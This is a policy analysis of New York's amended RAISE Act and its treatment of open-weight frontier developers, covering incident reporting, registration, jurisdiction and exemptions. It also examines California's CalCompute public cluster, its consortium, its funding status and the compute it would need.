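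The amended act also omits the Attorney General's power to seek an injunction, which the June text had listed beside the penalties. The Attorney General may not need it, since section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law allows injunctions against repeated or persistent illegality in business. That section could also matter to a small frontier developer that never publishes its transparency reports, because the RAISE Act's own penalties for reporting failures apply only to large developers.

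The release ban, like the distillation clause, may have been in force for eight days before Hochul signed the amendment, since Counsel Stack's *New York § 1424* (2026) reproduces a section of the June text with an effective date of 19 March 2026. Those eight days probably did not affect anyone who publishes weights.

Legislators weakened the reporting rule too. The amended act copies California's narrow definition of a critical safety incident, under which the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face did not have to be reported. The June text would probably have covered the hack, because its definition included a model acting on its own without a user's request, even if nobody was hurt.

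Reactions to the compromise were fairly positive. Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, welcomed the alignment with California as a step away from a patchwork of state laws. Assemblymember Alex Bores, who had sponsored the stronger bill, said the compromise "raised the floor for what AI safety legislation can look like", according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

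### What New York added to California's model

New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, much less time than California does, and an open-weight developer has little information of its own about incidents. The 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has happened, or learns enough to reasonably believe so. If a newspaper reports on Monday morning that a modified copy of a developer's model helped someone release a pathogen, the developer may have until Thursday morning to report it. The developer would have no server logs to check and might not have a copy of the modified model. The New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), the codified section, lets developers file an amended report later, so the first one can be brief.

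Large frontier developers also may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model even partly in New York unless they have filed a disclosure statement with the oversight office and paid a share of the office's costs. This requirement is a condition on release, but the office does not review the model or decide whether it is safe. The statement lists the company's names, addresses and contacts. A private company must also name everyone who owns at least 5% of it.

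The New York State Senate's text of the amendment calls the fees "pro rata shares" without explaining how the office must divide its costs. If the office spent $6 million a year and six companies paid equally, each would owe $1 million, equal to the maximum penalty for a first violation. The office might instead charge by revenue. A company that fails to register can face a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, on top of the fees it owes.

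The office's power to make rules could matter more in the long run. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* contrasts this with SB 53, which gives its overseeing agency no such broad power. The New York office could therefore impose new disclosure duties on open-weight developers without a new law. It would find it harder to justify a ban on publishing weights, since the legislature had just removed one and the act is about transparency.

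### The promise about modified models

Only one passage written for the final compromise addresses modifications by other people, and it appears in Hochul's approval memo for the original bill. Under that passage, if an unaffiliated third party has modified a frontier model, the developer's incident report "may describe limitations on the frontier developer's knowledge" (quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine).

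The sentence never became part of the law. It does not appear in the amendment's sections on reporting or violations, or in the codified section on rulemaking, which the New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026) reproduces. New York courts sometimes consult approval memos to determine a law's purpose, but a memo cannot add a clause to the law. The negotiators may have dropped the sentence or thought it unnecessary.

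They would have had good reason to think so. New York's incident reports, like California's, require only a few basic facts. A developer that does not know who modified the model, or how, can say so without misleading anyone. The memo's sentence would mainly have reassured a cautious lawyer that an incomplete report was acceptable.

The memo may even help the state. California's trade groups had asked for a much broader exemption, under which developers' obligations would not extend to models that others had substantially modified. Hochul's sentence implies that a developer will sometimes report incidents involving such models. If a developer argued that a retrained copy was no longer one of "its frontier models", the Attorney General could cite the memo as evidence that the governor and legislature thought it still was. The words "if any" after "incident report" weaken this argument because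 they leave open whether a report is necessary.

The oversight office could make the promise legally binding by adopting it as a rule. It could also add a question about modifications to the reporting form. This would help the state too, because officials would learn how often incidents involve copies that the original developer does not control.

### Blaming another person

Section 1427(3) of the amended act preserves a large frontier developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for a harm. The June text had almost the same clause. The clause seems well suited to open-weight developers, who will usually want to blame whoever modified or misused the model.

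The clause lets a developer make the argument but does not specify when it succeeds. It also has little relevance to the violations that remain in the act. If the state sues a company for failing to report an attack, the fact that a stranger carried it out is no defence. The company might seek a smaller penalty on that basis, because the amount depends on the severity of the violation. Under the June text, the argument could have been central to a case, since the state might have had to show that the developer's safeguards or its decision to publish created an unreasonable risk.

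The act gives victims no new right to sue, but it leaves existing law in place. A developer sued for negligence under that law can blame the attacker regardless of section 1427(3).

### Weights published abroad

The act covers only frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" at least partly in New York. Because of the word "operating", an open-weight model can meet this condition even if its developer has no office, customers or servers in the state. For example, if a company in Shanghai trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and publishes the weights on a public hub, the model is operating in New York once a bank in Manhattan downloads the weights and runs them on its own servers.

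The bank has no duties because it did not train the model. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that companies that only use, host or build on other people's models are not frontier developers. The hub should therefore have no duties either. The Shanghai company is a frontier developer and would have to publish a transparency report and report incidents. If its revenue were above $500 million, it would also need a framework.

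The company's duty to register is less certain. The scope clause depends on where the model is, but the registration rule depends on whether the developer itself develops, deploys or operates a model in New York. Offering a model for download worldwide probably counts as deploying it partly in the state. The company could try to avoid this by blocking New York addresses and forbidding use there in its licence. If someone in New York obtained a copy anyway, the company would have a good argument against registering, but the model would still be operating in the state and the other duties could apply.

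A company that hosts its model can leave New York by refusing to serve customers there, but an open-weight developer may have no reliable way to avoid the law because it cannot withdraw copies that New Yorkers already have. To enforce the law, the state would still need a court with jurisdiction over the Shanghai company and a way to collect any penalty. Jurisdiction usually requires more than a web page that New Yorkers can visit.

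### University research

The June text exempted accredited colleges and universities anywhere, to the extent that they were doing academic research. The amended act exempts only those in New York State, and only for research on AI models. The act would not apply to Cornell if it trained a frontier model for research and published the weights, but Stanford could be a large frontier developer for doing the same work, because its yearly revenue is well above $500 million and someone in New York would probably run the model.

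Nonprofit research groups such as EleutherAI have no exemption, although many publish weights for the same reasons universities do. The university exemption also may not protect a company that trains a model jointly with a university. Few universities can afford a training run of more than 10^26 FLOP, so for now the clause matters mostly as a precedent.

### Preparing for January 2027

The oversight office is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). Its registration portal opened on 10 November 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), and large frontier developers have until 1 January to register.

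A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act (*New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, EconoTimes, 2026). The unit is called ASSET, and its other work includes online scams, privacy and, from June 2027, protections for children who use chatbots (*New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats*, Fingerlakes1.com, 2026). It will also investigate possible harms from AI and help develop policy (*New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement*, StateScoop, 2026).

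New York politicians are considering stricter rules, some of which could reopen the dispute about open weights. Hochul said in September that the state could require safeguards such as a "kill switch" (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). Like SB 1047's shutdown duty, such a rule would raise the question of whether it covered copies that other people had downloaded. A proposed "RAISE Act 2.0" would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors and might limit the computing power that AI companies use (StateScoop, *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight*, 2026).

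Gounardes had introduced a shorter bill in May 2026, the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026). It would require the oversight office to set minimum standards for developers' frameworks by July 2028, "to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". Developers could no longer choose any precautions they liked. If the office decided that a model with dangerous abilities needed safeguards that users could not remove, a large company might again have to keep its weights private. The office would have to consult academics, civil society and foundation model developers, including developers below the compute threshold, so many open-weight developers would have a say in rules that did not yet apply to them.

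## CalCompute and public computing for open research

Besides lighter duties, both of Wiener's bills offered open-source developers the prospect of CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster for people who cannot afford the hardware that large AI companies own. Marketplace's *California explores possibility of public GPU infrastructure* (2025) named start-ups and nonprofit researchers as its likely users. Each bill provided only for a group to design the cluster, not for building it, and the design work could start only after the Legislature funded it.

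### From SB 1047 to SB 53

CalCompute was already part of SB 1047 when the August 2024 amendments favoured placing it within the University of California (UC). Calvin listed this among the changes for open source and wrote that it would support "open-source and academic AI research" that lacked access to large-scale computing. But the enrolled text in AGORA required only "reasonable efforts" to establish the cluster within UC "to the extent possible", and its section on CalCompute did not mention open source. The text did not reserve computing time for people who publish their models or require users to publish anything.

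After the veto, a January 2025 commentary (CalMatters, 2025) compared computing power to a highway system and urged lawmakers to keep working on CalCompute. Wiener added it to SB 53 at the end of February.

The enacted section, in AGORA's copy of SB 53, creates a consortium of 14 unpaid members within the Government Operations Agency.

| Seats | Members | Who appoints them |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | UC, other academic research institutions and national laboratories | Secretary of Government Operations |
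| 4 | Experts in technology and AI | Secretary of Government Operations |
| 3 | Labour organisations whose workers AI affects | Assembly Speaker |
| 3 | Ethicists, consumer advocates and other public-interest groups | Senate Rules Committee |

SB 1047 named the same kinds of members, along with state officials, but did not fix the number of each. Neither version reserved a seat for the open-source community, although SB 1047 reserved one on its Board of Frontier Models. An open-source developer could still join as one of the four experts.

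The consortium must survey California's existing computing resources, estimate what CalCompute would cost, and recommend how to fund and govern it. It must also propose a process for choosing users and projects, which is the most important question for open-weight developers and one the law does not settle. CalCompute must include "a fully owned and hosted cloud platform" and staff to run it, so the state could not meet the requirement just by giving out credits for commercial services.

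The agency must send the consortium's report to the Legislature by 1 January 2027, and the consortium then dissolves. Legislators would still have to decide whether to build anything. The whole section takes effect only once a budget act or another measure funds it, so the deadline doesn't bind the agency until then.

### Funding and progress up to December 2026

Governor Newsom's 2026–27 budget proposal requested money for a different part of SB 53, the Department of Technology's yearly review of the act's definitions. He asked for one permanent position and $360,000 in one-time funding, according to the Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 4 Agenda* (2026) for 23 April. The Government Operations Agency's three requests on the same agenda were for a teaching-grant programme, a civil rights office and an education council, not for CalCompute.

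CalCompute was also missing from the agency's five items on the committee's *Subcommittee No. 4 Agenda* (2026) for 28 May, near the end of the budget process. In late April, the Assembly Budget Committee's *Agenda Assembly Budget Subcommittee No. 5 on State Administration* (2026) included a long update on the agency's AI work that also omitted CalCompute.

These agendas do not rule out a later appropriation. On 1 September both houses passed amendments to the California Legislature's *Budget Act of 2026* (2026) that changed items for the Government Operations Agency and UC, and a larger item could include money for a small study.

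Other evidence suggests that little had happened. In May 2026 the UC CalCompute Coalition, a private group campaigning for the project, reported that nobody had appointed the consortium because appointments required an appropriation. In August the state's register of required reports listed the framework as due on 1 January 2027, with no filing date or link to a document (Government Operations Agency, *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*).

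UC did not seem to be preparing to host the cluster. In November it was considering its own AI infrastructure but had made no formal proposal, according to inewsource's *Why CA universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026). California's community colleges were further along and had asked the state for $21 million for the following year to develop a more independent AI network. The consortium, then, had probably never met by December 2026, and it had published no known framework.

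A private nonprofit also calls itself CalCompute, which has added some confusion. It sought $3,700 for AI tools and $10,000 for computing to help it write the report that SB 53 calls for, and it planned to deliver the report by the legal deadline. A "CalCompute report" that appears in January 2027 may therefore well be this group's. The nonprofit acknowledges that it is not a government agency. The law requires a report from the appointed consortium, so a private report could inform legislators but could not replace the consortium's.

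### Empire AI and the scale of a public cluster

New York has moved faster than California. Governor Hochul launched Empire AI in 2024 as a computing consortium for the state's universities, and its founding members include Columbia, Cornell, New York University and the two public university systems. The UC CalCompute Coalition puts Empire AI's funding at $400 million and considers the consortium the closest American counterpart to CalCompute.

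Empire AI's first machine, at the University at Buffalo, had roughly 100 Nvidia H100 GPUs, and the consortium has since planned larger ones. Empire AI mainly serves researchers at its member institutions, so an independent open-source developer would probably need a partner at one of them. CalCompute could admit a wider group, but only if California's consortium recommends it and the state builds the cluster.

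California's campuses already share some hardware through a network called CENIC AIR. The San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC) runs it with CENIC, a nonprofit that connects the state's schools and universities. Colleges buy and house their own machines, while the two organisations handle the operations that need specialists. As of March 2026, the network had 1,044 GPUs at more than 20 campuses, according to SDSC (2026).

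None of this comes near what a model above the legal threshold needs. At the speed assumed earlier, 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second for each GPU, the training time in seconds is

10^26 ÷ (number of GPUs × 4 × 10^14).

Finishing within a year would take about 7,900 dedicated GPUs. The table compares four clusters on three tasks. The first task, training one of the 6.9-billion-weight models from the data-filtering study by O'Brien and colleagues, took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The second, training a model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3, takes about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

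| Cluster | Model from the filtering study | DeepSeek-V3 scale | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 GPUs, about the size of Empire AI's first machine | 6.6 days | 2.6 years | 79 years |
| 1,044 GPUs, as in CENIC AIR | 15 hours | 3 months | 7.6 years |
| 5,000 GPUs, the coalition's figure for a federal research programme | 3 hours | 19 days | 19 months |
| 100,000 GPUs, roughly SB 1047's definition of a computing cluster | 10 minutes | 23 hours | 29 days |

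The figures are calculated as if every GPU were an H100 and all of them worked on a single model. This overstates CENIC AIR's capacity in particular, because its GPUs are spread across the state, and training one large model requires very fast connections between GPUs.

A public cluster that could train a 10^26-FLOP model in 90 days would need about 32,000 GPUs. At an assumed $30,000 each, the GPUs alone would cost about $960 million, more than twice Empire AI's funding, excluding buildings, electricity and staff. Renting the same computing at $2 per GPU-hour would cost about $139 million, or a third of Empire AI's funding, for one model. A public cluster also serves many users, and few would accept a long closure so that one group could train a large model.

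A modest cluster would, however, greatly help smaller research projects. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI told Marketplace that even the best-equipped universities typically have only a few hundred advanced GPUs. With 1,000 GPUs, a team could repeat the filtering experiment every day with a different filter.

### Does public computing answer the open-source objection?

The open-source objection to SB 1047 was mostly about the legal risk of publishing a model, while CalCompute would have reduced the cost of training one. CalCompute would have done almost nothing for the developers with the most to fear from the bill, because a company that can pay for 10^26 FLOP does not need a public cluster. Researchers who depend on a public cluster are very unlikely to use that much compute, so most of those CalCompute helped would have had no duties under the bill.

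Under SB 1047, only individuals and nongovernmental groups could be developers. UC is a public body, so if it had trained a covered model on CalCompute, it could have argued that it was not a developer and had no duties when it published the weights. Stanford or EleutherAI could not have used that argument for the same work. SB 53 does not define "person" and has no exemption for work on CalCompute, whereas New York's amended RAISE Act exempts Empire AI.

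Academics could have lost more from SB 1047 than they gained from CalCompute. Much university research starts from models that companies have trained and published. If Meta had kept its largest models private because of legal risk, a professor with free computing time would have had fewer strong models to fine-tune or examine. A cluster of 5,000 GPUs could have trained some replacements on the scale of DeepSeek-V3, but not frontier models. Colleges now considering in-house alternatives to ChatGPT would probably also have to rely on open-weight models that others had trained.

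Public computing is easier to justify as a way to produce evidence. Stella Biderman, who heads EleutherAI, told Marketplace that companies may avoid publishing research that could expose them to regulation or liability, and compared this to tobacco companies and lung cancer. EleutherAI relies on grants and donated cloud services for work such as the filtering study. Biderman values research that needs no help from large technology companies, and public computing could let more groups do such research at a larger scale.

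Such research could reduce the legal risk indirectly. An open-weight developer accused of carelessness would be in a much stronger position if independent studies had shown which safeguards survive fine-tuning and the developer had used them. But the research would have arrived years after the duties took effect. SB 1047 would have required audits from January 2026, when the consortium's first report was due and the state would not yet have bought any GPUs.

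Other researchers supported public computing for reasons unrelated to liability. Wald worried that if only five companies can study the most advanced models, nobody will do the curiosity-driven work that led to inventions such as the internet. Hanna Hajishirzi, a University of Washington computer scientist who works on fully open models with the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, wanted access to extend beyond a few nonprofits and universities. She thought governments would have to build new infrastructure, because most federal supercomputers are not designed for modern AI, and probably also subsidise commercial providers.

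There is no sign that CalCompute changed anyone's position on SB 1047. EleutherAI stood to gain from public computing but still signed the August 2024 letter asking for changes to the bill. Fei-Fei Li, who co-directs Wald's institute and has long campaigned for a national computing resource for researchers, opposed the bill even though it included CalCompute. When Mozilla welcomed some of the amendments, it singled out a provision other than CalCompute. Anthropic's requests were mostly about enforcement.

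CalCompute probably mattered more to the bill's supporters. One of SB 1047's sponsors, Economic Security California Action, belongs to a movement concerned with concentrated economic power, and the commentary CalMatters published after the veto presented public computing as a way to reduce large technology companies' control over AI. People with that concern could support CalCompute regardless of how dangerous they thought open weights were.
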